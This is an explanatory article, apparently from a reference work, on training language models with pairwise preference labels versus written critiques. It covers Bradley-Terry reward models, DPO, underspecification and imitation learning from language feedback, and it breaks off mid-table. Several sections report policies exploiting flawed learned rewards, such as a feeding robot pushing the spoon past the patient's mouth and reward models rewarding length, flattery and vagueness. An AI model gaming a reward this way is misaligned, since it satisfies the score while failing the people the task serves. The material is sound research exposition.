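# Natural-language feedback and pairwise preference labels for finetuning language models

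## What are preference labels and language feedback, and how does each train a model?

Preference labels and language feedback are two kinds of judgement that developers collect about a language model's answers and then use to train the model. A pairwise preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a judge preferred. Language feedback is free text that points out a mistake in an answer, proposes an improvement, or explains why one answer is better than another. Training on labels is the standard approach. Training on language feedback is a smaller line of research, about ten years old, and it appeals to researchers because judges usually have a reason for their choice that a label doesn't record.

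### Finetuning, policies and reward models

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from an enormous amount of text. It can then continue a text, but it does not reliably answer a question. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Without further training, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush and then drifted into Florida politics, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on the same Llama model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms and then stopped.

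The two models differ because of finetuning, which is further training, on much less data, that adjusts a model towards a particular use. The simplest form is imitation, in which developers show the model good answers and training raises the probability of each token in them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the training objective for imitation does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms. Preference training is meant to optimize for quality as people judge it.

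This section uses two terms from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a system tries actions and adjusts to the rewards they bring. The policy is the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The reward model is a second model that scores answers or predicts which one a judge would prefer. It usually outputs a scalar reward, a single number per answer.

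### From a label to a trained model

Stiennon and colleagues, working at OpenAI, trained models to summarize posts from the forum Reddit. In one of those posts, a man of 20 has his first ever date the next day. He met the girl at a festival a few days ago, the two of them will cycle half an hour to the beach, and he is nervous and wants tips. Two of the OpenAI models summarized the post, in substance as follows:

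- Summary A: first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach; a bit nervous and excited; would like tips on what to do and bring.
- Summary B: going to the beach on a date with a girl he met a few days ago; what should he bring, and what should they do?

If a judge reads the post and both summaries and prefers A, the label is just "A". The judge might also write a one-sentence critique of B, such as "It leaves out that this is his first ever date."

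To turn the label into training, developers need an assumption about how preferences relate to rewards. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers to the same prompt, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point for A gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability. The formula also allows for inconsistency among judges. In the OpenAI project, the hired judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

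Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters that make the labels in the data most probable. Stiennon and colleagues started from a model that could already summarize, added a layer that outputs one number, and minimized the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over their comparisons. If the reward model gives A 1.5 and B 0.5, the loss is 0.31 when the label is "A". If the label were "B", the loss would be 1.31, and training would push harder on the two scores, raising B's and lowering A's. The group released 64,832 such comparisons.

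The next stage needs no judge. The policy writes a summary of a new post, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The policy does not maximize the score alone. It maximizes

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where x is the post, y the summary, π the policy and π_ref the model from which training started. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved away from another. The constant β sets how much that movement costs. Stiennon and colleagues give two purposes for this penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the summaries close to those the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores mean something.

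People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way over the ones Reddit users had written 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries was preferred 43% of the time. Part of the gain came from the preference-trained models writing longer summaries, and controlling for length lowered their preference rate by about five percentage points.

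Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later and shorter method, uses the same labels without a separate reward model. In the known solution to the KL-penalized objective, an answer's reward equals β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the difference between two rewards, so the expression can be substituted directly into the Bradley–Terry formula. DPO then trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs. In the beach example, it would raise the probability of summary A relative to that of summary B, each measured against the starting model.

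Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without training the policy. The policy generates N answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Developers can also finetune the policy on these top-scoring answers, a technique called rejection sampling.

In current practice, preference training is one of several stages. Lambert places it between imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. He thinks it mainly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Preference datasets have also grown, and Tülu 3 used about a million preference pairs. Language models now often replace people as judges. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing body of work that takes this approach because human judges are slow and expensive.

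### What counts as language feedback

A judge can say more than "A" in several ways, which research papers do not always distinguish. The table shows each one applied to the beach post.

| Type of feedback | What the judge gives | Language feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference label | "A" | No |
| Numerical score | B: 4 out of 7 | No |
| Critique | "B leaves out that this is his first ever date." | Yes |
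| Suggested fix | "Say in B that he has never been on a date before." | Yes |
| Rationale | "A is better because it says this is his first date, which is why he is asking." | Yes |
| Edited answer | Summary B with "first ever" inserted before "date" | No, though it is text |
| Full demonstration | A new summary that the judge writes from scratch | No, though it is text |

A critique assesses a single answer, while a rationale explains a choice between two. An edited answer or a demonstration shows the model what to write without commenting on its output. An edited answer also provides a preference label without separate labeling, assuming the judge prefers the edited version to the original.

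Terminology varies between papers. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), "critique" means any direct verdict on a single piece of behaviour, often just good or bad, and written comments count as "natural language". Kaufmann and colleagues note that comparisons are easier to give than ratings and less affected by differences in how judges use a rating scale, but that each comparison conveys little information. Jiang and colleagues point out that comparisons and rankings don't show how strong a preference was or the reasons for it.

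People who write freely give several types of feedback. In an experiment described below, a chatbot asked its users what it should have said. In a sample of 200 replies, 53% were lines the bot could have used word for word, 24.5% wrapped such a line in a suggestion ("you could say..."), 14.5% were instructions, and 8% offered several options.

### The first systems that learned from text

The idea predates today's chatbots. In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) had a program read statements about small simulated worlds, such as "John moved to the bathroom", answer questions such as "Where is John?", and receive replies from a scripted teacher. Weston set up ten forms of teaching. In some, the teacher said only whether the answer was right or wrong. In others, it gave the correct answer, a hint ("they are upstairs") or a reason ("because John moved to the bathroom"). Some replies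 came with a separate numerical reward.

One of the learning methods, forward prediction, ignored rewards and trained the program to predict what the teacher would say next. With no rewards in the data, the program still answered 98% to 100% of new questions correctly. A method that copied only rewarded answers had nothing to copy and stayed below 30%. Weston's explanation is that nobody can predict whether the teacher will say "right" or "wrong" without working out the right answer.

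The content of the reply also mattered. When only a tenth of the answers in the training data were correct, forward prediction reached 54% from right-or-wrong replies and 99% from hints. This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of text, because the right-or-wrong setting also included rewards, and the method that used them reached 92%. Combining the two methods gave the best results overall. These results come from template sentences in a toy world. On questions about films, forward prediction without rewards reached only 53% to 60%.

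Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, extended the method to a program that keeps learning while it answers. They found that the program needed a balance of positive and negative replies. If one kind dominated, the program could end up making the same prediction for every input.

In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (2019), Hancock, Bordes and colleagues replaced the scripted teacher with crowdworkers. Their chatbot estimated from each reply whether its partner was satisfied. If not, it apologized and asked, "What should I have said instead?" They then trained it to predict the answers, without cleaning or sorting them. In the test, the bot had to pick the right next line of a conversation from 20 candidates. With 20,000 ordinary training examples it scored 30.3%, and adding 60,000 pieces of feedback raised that to 37.8%. With 131,000 ordinary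 examples, the same feedback added only about one point. Hancock and colleagues also found that 20,000 pieces of feedback helped about as much as 60,000 examples from conversations that were going well, presumably because each piece of feedback addressed a mistake.

These systems chose among ready-made answers. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to OpenAI's GPT-3, a large model that writes its own. They wrote critiques of 100 summaries of Reddit posts, had a model rewrite each summary using its critique, and finetuned GPT-3 on the rewritten versions. Many of the critiques work like the sentence about the beach date. One pointed out that a summary had left out the reason a woman's boyfriend had invited her for Mother's Day, which was that she could not spend it with her own mother.

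The finetuned model's summaries beat the ones Reddit users had written 51% of the time, with a standard error of five points. A model finetuned on the summaries from before the critiques did so 44% of the time. The test covered 100 posts and one author did the judging, so it shows only that the method can work with very little data. It did not include a model trained on preference labels for the same posts, so it does not show that language feedback is better than preference labels for training.

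### Three routes from text to training

The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much of the feedback's text the training signal keeps. Methods that train on whole critiques keep the most. Next are methods that use a written judgement only to select which of the model's answers to train on, followed by methods that reduce judgements to a score for each step of an answer. Preference training keeps the least, because it reduces a comparison to a single number.

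The ordering is useful but rough. Tayal and colleagues put some methods at the full-text end even though they use the critique only to get a better answer and then train on that answer alone, so the policy never sees the critique. At the other end, there is often no text to compress, because the judge chose an answer without writing a critique.

Language feedback can enter training in more than one way. One is to have the policy imitate a refinement. In the example of summary B, a model reads the critique and rewrites B to mention the first date, and the policy trains on the new summary as though a person had supplied it. Scheurer and colleagues used this method, which was later named Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF).

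Another method uses the text itself to update the policy. For instance, the policy can learn to write the summary it would have written after reading the critique, but without seeing the critique. The text can also be used to train the reward model, so that it learns to score B lower for the missing fact and not for some other difference from A. Some of these reward models write their own critique before giving a verdict. Training can then proceed as it does with labels, with the reward model scoring new summaries and the policy learning from the scores.

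## What does a pairwise label leave unsaid?

In the beach example, a judge could have chosen "A" because they wanted the first date mentioned, liked that the summary mentions nerves, or thought the cycling mattered. The label would be the same in each case, so whether a reward model trained on it learns to reward the right feature depends on the other comparisons in the data.

### How much information a label carries

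A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, give this limit as one reason for teaching robots with sentences instead of comparisons.

Real labels carry less, because judges make mistakes. Suppose two judges agree on 70% of pairs, which is close to the 73% among OpenAI's own researchers in the summarization project. Suppose also that every pair has a correct label, and that each judge independently gets it wrong with the same probability e, whichever answer is better. The judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

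(1 − e)² + e² = 0.70, so e ≈ 0.18

The information left in one label is one bit minus the uncertainty about whether the label is wrong:

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) ≈ 0.31 bit

The result depends on mistakes being spread evenly over the pairs. If judges always agreed on 40% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would also agree 70% of the time. The average label would then carry 0.4 bit, all of it from the pairs they always agreed on.

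A sentence can carry more information than a pairwise label. If a judge cares about one of eight equally likely qualities, naming it supplies three bits. Ten labels at 0.31 bit each would supply about as much, but they would be enough to identify the quality only if the pairs were ideal for telling the eight apart. Yang and colleagues point out that a user's choice of what to say is also informative. A user who tells a robot to "move farther from the stove" indicates that a more distant path would be better. Because the user chose this remark over all the others available, distance from the stove probably matters more than, for example, speed. Their training objective has a separate term for each inference.

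A critique helps only if it carries information about what the judge values, so a longer critique is not necessarily more useful. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for a learner that receives text and never sees its reward. The paper measures feedback by how far it narrows down the possible reward functions, so random text of any length is uninformative.

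In one of their examples, the learner must find a hidden solution of L steps, with S options for each step. A combination lock with five dials of ten digits works the same way. A learner told only "wrong" after each failed attempt may need up to 100,000 tries. If told the position of the first wrong dial, the learner needs about 50, and if also told the correct digit for that dial, about five. A learner told the whole combination needs one. In general, the difficulty grows in proportion to S^L, S × L and L for the first three kinds of feedback and stays constant for the last. These results assume that the feedback is right on average and that the learner can interpret it. The baseline is a right-or-wrong verdict rather than a pairwise comparison, so the example doesn't measure the advantage of text over preference labels.

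### When two qualities always move together

A large number of labels can make up for how little each one carries, but only if the pairs differ in the right ways. Suppose the judges' reward depends on two qualities:

r = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length

Suppose also that in every pair, one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the other. The difference in reward is then always w₁ + w₂, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only this difference. If judges choose the longer, more accurate answer 88% of the time, the best fit is w₁ + w₂ = 2. Any two weights with that sum fit the labels equally well.

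A new prompt has a short accurate answer (accuracy 3, length 1) and a long inaccurate one (accuracy 1, length 3). The table shows how four of the equally good fits score the two answers.

| w₁ (accuracy) | w₂ (length) | Reward gap in the training pairs | Short accurate answer | Long inaccurate answer | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 8 | 0 | Short |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | Short |
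| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Long |

This is underspecification, where many reward functions fit the same feedback equally well but disagree on new cases. Another million labels of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the sum, but they wouldn't help estimate w₁ − w₂, which the new case depends on. Testing the reward model on unseen pairs from the same source wouldn't reveal the problem either, since all four versions would predict them equally well.

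A judge can settle this with one sentence. "I chose it because it is accurate, and the length made no difference" means that w₂ = 0, so w₁ = 2 and the short answer wins. The vaguer "it is more accurate" rules out the last row of the table but not the tie. Making a reward model's scores consistent with such a sentence is a separate problem.

Training still produces a single reward model if nobody gives a reason for the preference. A common technique penalizes large weights, and the smallest weights that add up to 2 are w₁ = w₂ = 1. The reward model then gives the same reward for a unit of length as for a unit of accuracy, though no judge said the two were equally important.

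In real data the two qualities are rarely perfectly correlated, but they can come close. An easy way to make preference pairs is to take the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) measured such pairs from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The preferred answer was longer about 82% of the time, with a median difference of more than 500 characters. In pairs from another model family, Olmo 2, it was longer only 55% of the time, so the confounding depends heavily on which models produce the answers.

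### What the Bradley–Terry model cannot recover

However varied the pairs are, pairwise labels don't show how responses to different prompts compare. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that a reward model's scores for each prompt can have their own arbitrary offset, since only the differences between scores affect the fit. A score of 5 for a poem and 2 for a proof therefore doesn't show that the poem is better. The offsets also complicate combining several reward models, since the median of scores with different offsets is meaningless. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

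A pairwise label also leaves the size of the preference uncertain. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size from how consistently judges choose one answer over the other. If correcting a typo makes an answer win 99% of comparisons with the uncorrected version, the fitted reward gap is 4.6. If correcting a medical error makes an answer win only 60%, because many judges miss the error, the gap is 0.4.

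*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm given only the order of answers can always select the best available model, because the order doesn't show whether a gain on one prompt outweighs a loss on another. Training makes such trade-offs anyway. The paper tracked 100 held-out examples during a DPO run, and performance on some of them got steadily worse.

Pairwise labels also don't show which answers appeal to the same people. Suppose users compare two brief answers of equal quality and one detailed answer. Half the users like brevity and half like detail, so every pair splits 50–50. Every pair would also split 50–50 if each user's liking for one answer had nothing to do with their liking for the others. Asking users to pick the best of the three distinguishes these cases. The detailed answer gets half the votes and each brief answer a quarter if users differ over length,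 but each answer gets a third if their likings are unrelated.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study a standard model in which users' rewards for the answers follow a joint normal distribution. They prove that with three or more answers, infinitely many versions of this model produce exactly the same pairwise choices. Having users pick the best of three answers determines both the average rewards and the correlations, apart from an arbitrary shift and scale. The correlations matter for personalization because they let a system predict from one choice what else a user will like. A slightly richer label can thus recover some of what pairwise labels leave out, even without text.

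### High test accuracy with the wrong reward

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied underspecification in simulated robots, where they knew the true reward. Causal confusion is their term for a model that relies on something correlated with the reward instead of its cause. In the main experiments, a program labelled pairs of robot runs according to the true reward, so none of the labels were mistaken. The training sets contained 780, 7,140 and 52,326 labels. The researchers tested each reward model on 1,770 pairs from unseen runs and then trained a policy to maximize its scores. These are the results for the largest training set:

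| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Policy's success with the learned reward | Policy's success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target with an arm | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient with a spoon | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch a patient's itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97% |

The feeding robot shows how both numbers can be true. In nearly all the training runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. A reward for moving the spoon in that direction therefore fitted the labels about as well as a reward for getting close to the mouth. The policy pushed the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The learned reward gave this policy an average score of 277, against 124 for a policy that fed the patient properly, so reinforcement learning had worked as intended.

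More labels of the same kind helped unevenly. Success at feeding rose from 6% with the smallest training set to 44% and then 60% with larger ones, while scratching stayed near zero. The one clear exception was HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, whose learned reward roughly matched the true one with 7,140 labels or more. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task, since its reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

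Performance improved drastically on the reaching task when the researchers removed irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds, and on the scratching task when they added an input that recorded whether a scratch had succeeded. Both changes give the reward model information about which qualities matter, much as a written reason might. However, these reward models were small networks trained from scratch, whereas a language model already has some concept of accuracy or politeness before it sees any labels.

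### What fills the gap in language models

That prior knowledge doesn't remove the ambiguity. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five copies of Google's T5 language model from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and finetuned each one five times on the same preference data. The resulting 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on unseen pairs. At the largest model size, those trained on the Reddit summary comparisons averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

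The reward models diverged once the researchers used them to select answers or train a language model. In best-of-16 sampling, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time. Some of those disagreements could be harmless choices between nearly equal answers, but reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the selected answers significantly lower than the model that selected them did. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement.

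Eisenstein and colleagues then tried ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models so that their individual errors partly cancel. Ensembles gave better results than single reward models, especially when the members came from different pretraining runs, but they could not correct errors that all members shared. For instance, policies trained for summary quality still wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants still overused formulaic answer formats.

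The starting model influences a reward model's values as well as its style. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one starting from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest, and the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, and those built on Gemma to words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the original language models, and again in reward models they trained themselves with identical data and settings. More preference data narrowed the difference, but it persisted. One-word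 answers are unlike most preference data, so these prompts show how a reward model scores answers when the labels give little guidance.

Length and style are the best-documented cases of a reward model relying on the wrong quality. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to change mainly one quality at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They compared the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same public preference data, with the majority vote of three people. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases on average across the five qualities, and in more than 50% for jargon and for vagueness. The rate was only about 15% for list formatting because people liked the lists too, so a preference for a style is not necessarily an error.

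The training data contained milder versions of the same tendencies. When only one of two answers used a list, judges chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five qualities correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that training turns small imbalances in the data into strong biases.

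Developers have tried to correct for length directly, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on mathematics answers that were equally correct but differed in length. A model built on the older DeBERTa network gave longer answers higher scores, while some state-of-the-art models had overcorrected and penalized them.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found that correcting one bias can also produce another. They trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for each token from its reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence and were less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither side effect occurred in training without the penalty. Their explanation is that length and a confident tone both correlate with quality in the data, so when a policy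 can no longer gain reward from one, training reinforces the other.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot tell from scores on a fixed test set whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another quality. To find out, the developer has to examine what the newly trained policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none reported the evidence needed to tell the difference.

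### Judges with different reasons

So far we have assumed that all judges share one consistent set of values, which their labels fail to reveal. Real judges differ from one another, and the same person may weigh things differently depending on the question.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators judge the same answers from a small language model in two ways. Annotators scored single answers from 1 to 7, and separately chose the better of two answers or called them equal. In about 60% of 500 human comparisons, the annotators' verdict on the pair did not match their scores. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 did the same tasks and was about as inconsistent.

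The 60% figure overstates the conflict between the two methods. Only 14% of the human comparisons were outright reversals, in which the scores favoured one answer and the direct choice favoured the other. In the remaining mismatches, one method produced a tie and the other did not. Some of the inconsistency is also ordinary disagreement between people, since annotators making the same kind of pairwise choice agreed only 63% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie.

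Different priorities explain part of the disagreement between annotators who compare answers and those who score them separately. Bansal and colleagues asked some annotators for their reasons. In one case, those comparing two answers chose the denser one because they found the other dull, while those scoring the answers separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions. Without these explanations, the scores and choices would have shown that the annotators disagreed, but not why.

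The method of judging also affected which training data looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, used each for best-of-64 sampling, and measured the increase in win rate against an older OpenAI model. When people judged by direct comparison, the win rate rose 11.2 points with the comparison-trained reward model and 5.3 with the score-trained one. When people judged by scoring, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively.

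*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In its example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions, and users say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users are from high-income families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

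Suppose 80% of users gain one unit of benefit when the chatbot omits the grant, and the other 20% lose ten. The average user loses 1.2 units, yet the answer without the grant wins 80% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model gives it the higher reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, such a model ranks answers by their average probability of beating the alternatives, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The ranking doesn't depend on how much each person gains or loses. A user who wrote "I wouldn't qualify for this grant" would have revealed the missing fact.

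The problem also occurs in Anthropic's widely used public preference dataset, which combines comparisons from judges looking for helpful answers with comparisons from judges looking for harmless ones. A reward model trained on both isn't told which instruction each judge was following. Siththaranjan and colleagues had their reward model estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. The range widened where the two goals conflicted. Favouring answers whose scores were acceptable even at the low end of the range made the model much less likely to prefer answers that complied with harmful requests. The method detects conflicts without written feedback, but it doesn't explain them.

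### Could better-chosen pairs replace reasons?

Much of this evidence may reflect a poor choice of pairs rather than a limit of the label format. In the accuracy-and-length example, the judge doesn't have to write anything, because a few pairs of equally long answers that differ in accuracy would reveal w₁, and subtracting it from the known sum would give w₂.

If ten qualities contribute separately to the reward, this approach can find all their weights with ten sets of pairs, each varying one quality. With 100 labels per set, or 1,000 in total, the standard error of each preference rate is at most five percentage points. By comparison, OpenAI released 64,832 comparisons for summarization. Interactions between qualities, as when length helps an essay but spoils a yes-or-no answer, increase the number of labels needed because ten qualities form 45 pairs of qualities to test.

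Richer feedback on badly chosen examples can fail in the same way. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained reward models on the exact reward for each step, not preference labels. In one small grid world, an agent earned a point for reaching a goal square, and it hid the square from view by standing on it. The reward model learned to give a point whenever no goal was visible. When the researchers deleted the goal, the model still gave nearly the full reward. Exact rewards could not prevent this, because the training data contained no case where the goal was out of view for any other reason.

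Experiments with better-chosen pairs partly support the reply. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the rejected answer was the one they had rewritten to be longer, vaguer or more flattering. This reduced the rate of conflict with human judgement from 39.4% to 32.5%, and general performance on a standard reward-model benchmark held up, but most of the conflict remained.

In some of the tasks in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024), an agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves and settles when it stops. Since the training trajectories tend to stop at the goal, a reward model can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. The paper tests an algorithm that requests the comparisons predicted to reduce the reward model's uncertainty most, and sorts the trajectories into a complete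 ranking. With the same number of labels, it achieved higher average returns than standard preference training in all six tasks. The advantage was tiny in one of them, and with only five runs per task, the statistical evidence is modest.

Useful pairs also occur naturally. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test set from a public collection of human votes on chatbot answers, using cases in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer.

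The main weakness of the reply is that someone has to suspect that a quality matters before they can vary it. Length is an obvious candidate, but few people would have thought to test whether the robot's reward depended on which side of the mouth the spoon was on. Automatic selection doesn't fully solve this. Tien and colleagues spent 50 rounds collecting new runs from the latest policy, labelling them and continuing training, and the policies still performed poorly. Changing one quality at a time is also difficult in text, because a longer answer usually contains more claims. Bharadwaj and colleagues had to rewrite both answers in each pair so that side effects of the rewriting would not distort the comparison.

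A judge who writes a reason can identify a quality that nobody had listed in advance, even on a pair where labels alone are ambiguous. But the reason covers only what the judge noticed and could put into words, and a vague reason like "it reads better" leaves almost as many possible explanations for the choice as the label did.

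## How does a model learn from critiques by rewriting its answers?

Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) finetunes the policy on answers rewritten with the help of a critique. It was first tried in the 2022 pilot, with 100 critiques. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2023) named the method, justified it mathematically and tested it on a larger scale, with critiques of 5,000 summaries.

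### One round of ILF

The policy first summarizes a post. In the beach example it writes summary B, and a person comments, "It leaves out that this is his first ever date." A second model, the refiner, reads the post, the summary and the critique, and writes several new versions. Three of them might be:

- Refinement 1: "First ever date tomorrow, at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago. What should he bring, and what should they do?"
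- Refinement 2: "Cycling to the beach tomorrow with a girl he met at a festival. What should he bring, and what should they do?"
- Refinement 3: "First ever date tomorrow. Any tips?"

To select one of the refinements, Scheurer and colleagues asked a language model, "Does this new summary incorporate the feedback provided?" They scored each refinement by dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No", so 0.6 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" gives 0.75. Because models are sensitive to phrasing, they averaged the scores over five wordings of the question, then kept the highest-scoring of five refinements. Refinement 2 should score low because it ignores the critique.

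The policy is then finetuned to produce the selected refinement from the post alone, without summary B or the critique, so it learns to write the better summary on the first attempt. Training weights every token of the refinement equally and doesn't mark "first ever date" as the part that addresses the critique. The policy can learn the general lesson only from many posts whose refinements have something in common, such as mentioning why the person is asking.

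The finetuned policy can then write new summaries, people can critique those, and the loop starts again.

In the main experiment, OpenAI's text-davinci-001 wrote the initial summaries, refined them and scored the refinements. The policy was the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because OpenAI did not let customers finetune text-davinci-001. The critiques therefore addressed a related model's mistakes rather than the policy's own.

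### The derivation

The mathematical justification starts from an ideal distribution p\*, in which better answers are more probable:

p\*(x₁ | c) ∝ exp(β R(x₁, c))

Here c is the post, x₁ is a summary, and R is the summary's quality as people would judge it. The larger the constant β, the more the distribution concentrates on the best summaries. This β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty used in preference training. If a post had only three possible summaries, with qualities of 3, 2 and 1, their probabilities would be 67%, 24% and 9% with β = 1, and the best summary's probability would rise to 99.3% with β = 5.

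The aim is to bring the policy close to p\*, as measured by KL divergence. If developers could draw summaries from p\*, ordinary finetuning on those summaries would do this. They can't, because they would need to know the quality of every possible summary. ILF draws from a more convenient distribution instead, called the proposal distribution:

q(x₁ | c) = Σ π(x₀ | c) · p(f | c, x₀) · π_refine(x₁ | c, x₀, f)

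The three factors correspond to the steps of the loop, in which the policy writes an initial summary x₀, a person writes a critique f, and the refiner writes x₁. The sum runs over all initial summaries and critiques that could have led to x₁.

Importance sampling corrects for drawing samples from q instead of the target distribution p\* by giving each sample the weight p\*/q. If p\* gives a summary a probability of 20% and q gives it 5%, the sample counts four times. The correction is unreliable when q rarely produces good answers, since a few samples then get nearly all the weight. Critiques help by moving q towards answers that people would like.

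Computing the weights requires q, and nobody can add up every critique a person might have written. Scheurer and colleagues assume that q is the same for all the sampled refinements, on the grounds that good critiques make them all about equally good. The weights then depend only on exp(βR). They also let β go to infinity, which puts all the weight on the best refinement, x₁\*. This leaves

loss = −log π(x₁\* | c)

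which is ordinary imitation of one refinement per post.

The assumption about q is strictly false. If a refiner gives each token a probability of one half on average, a particular 40-token summary is 1,024 times less likely than a particular 30-token one. But the error matters little as β grows, because any gap in quality eventually outweighs a fixed ratio of probabilities. In the limit, the best of the five refinements gets all the weight, whatever q is.

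Taking β to infinity is harder to defend. Scheurer and colleagues present ILF as a way to learn a diverse set of good answers, whereas reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest reward. But in this limit, p\* includes only the best answer. In practice, the policy imitates the best of the refiner's five summaries, even if all five are poor.

The derivation also needs R, which nobody can observe for summaries, so the selector's score is used instead. That score measures whether a refinement uses the critique, not how good the refinement is. Refinement 3 mentions the first date but leaves out the beach, and it could still score well. People preferred the selected refinements to randomly chosen ones 56% of the time, with a standard error of three points. They preferred the longest refinements to randomly chosen ones 65% of the time, partly because 77% of the critiques concerned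 missing information, which a longer summary is more likely to contain.

### Can the refiner follow a critique?

ILF depends on a refiner that follows the critique. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by giving models sentences with up to ten insults and instructions to remove one, two or three of them. In one example, the model had to remove "jerk" from "You are such a jerk, and a nice person, and an idiot" and change nothing else. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the target sentence exactly.

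The largest GPT-3 model succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2%, 1.7% and 1.2% for the three smaller ones. Versions finetuned to follow instructions did no better, with 35.8% for the largest. Success required an exact match, so even a stray comma counted as a failure, but the same rule applied to every model. The researchers used only the largest models from then on.

They next had people compare refinements of real summaries with the initial summaries, using 500 posts. Crowdworkers separately checked whether each refinement addressed the most important point of the critique. The table also includes the win rate of human-written summaries, taken from *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024), a journal paper that combines the summarization work with experiments on code.

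| New summary | Win rate against the initial summary | Deals with the critique's main point |
|---|---|---|
| Model rewrites without a critique | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Model rewrites with the critique | 63.9% | 49.6% |
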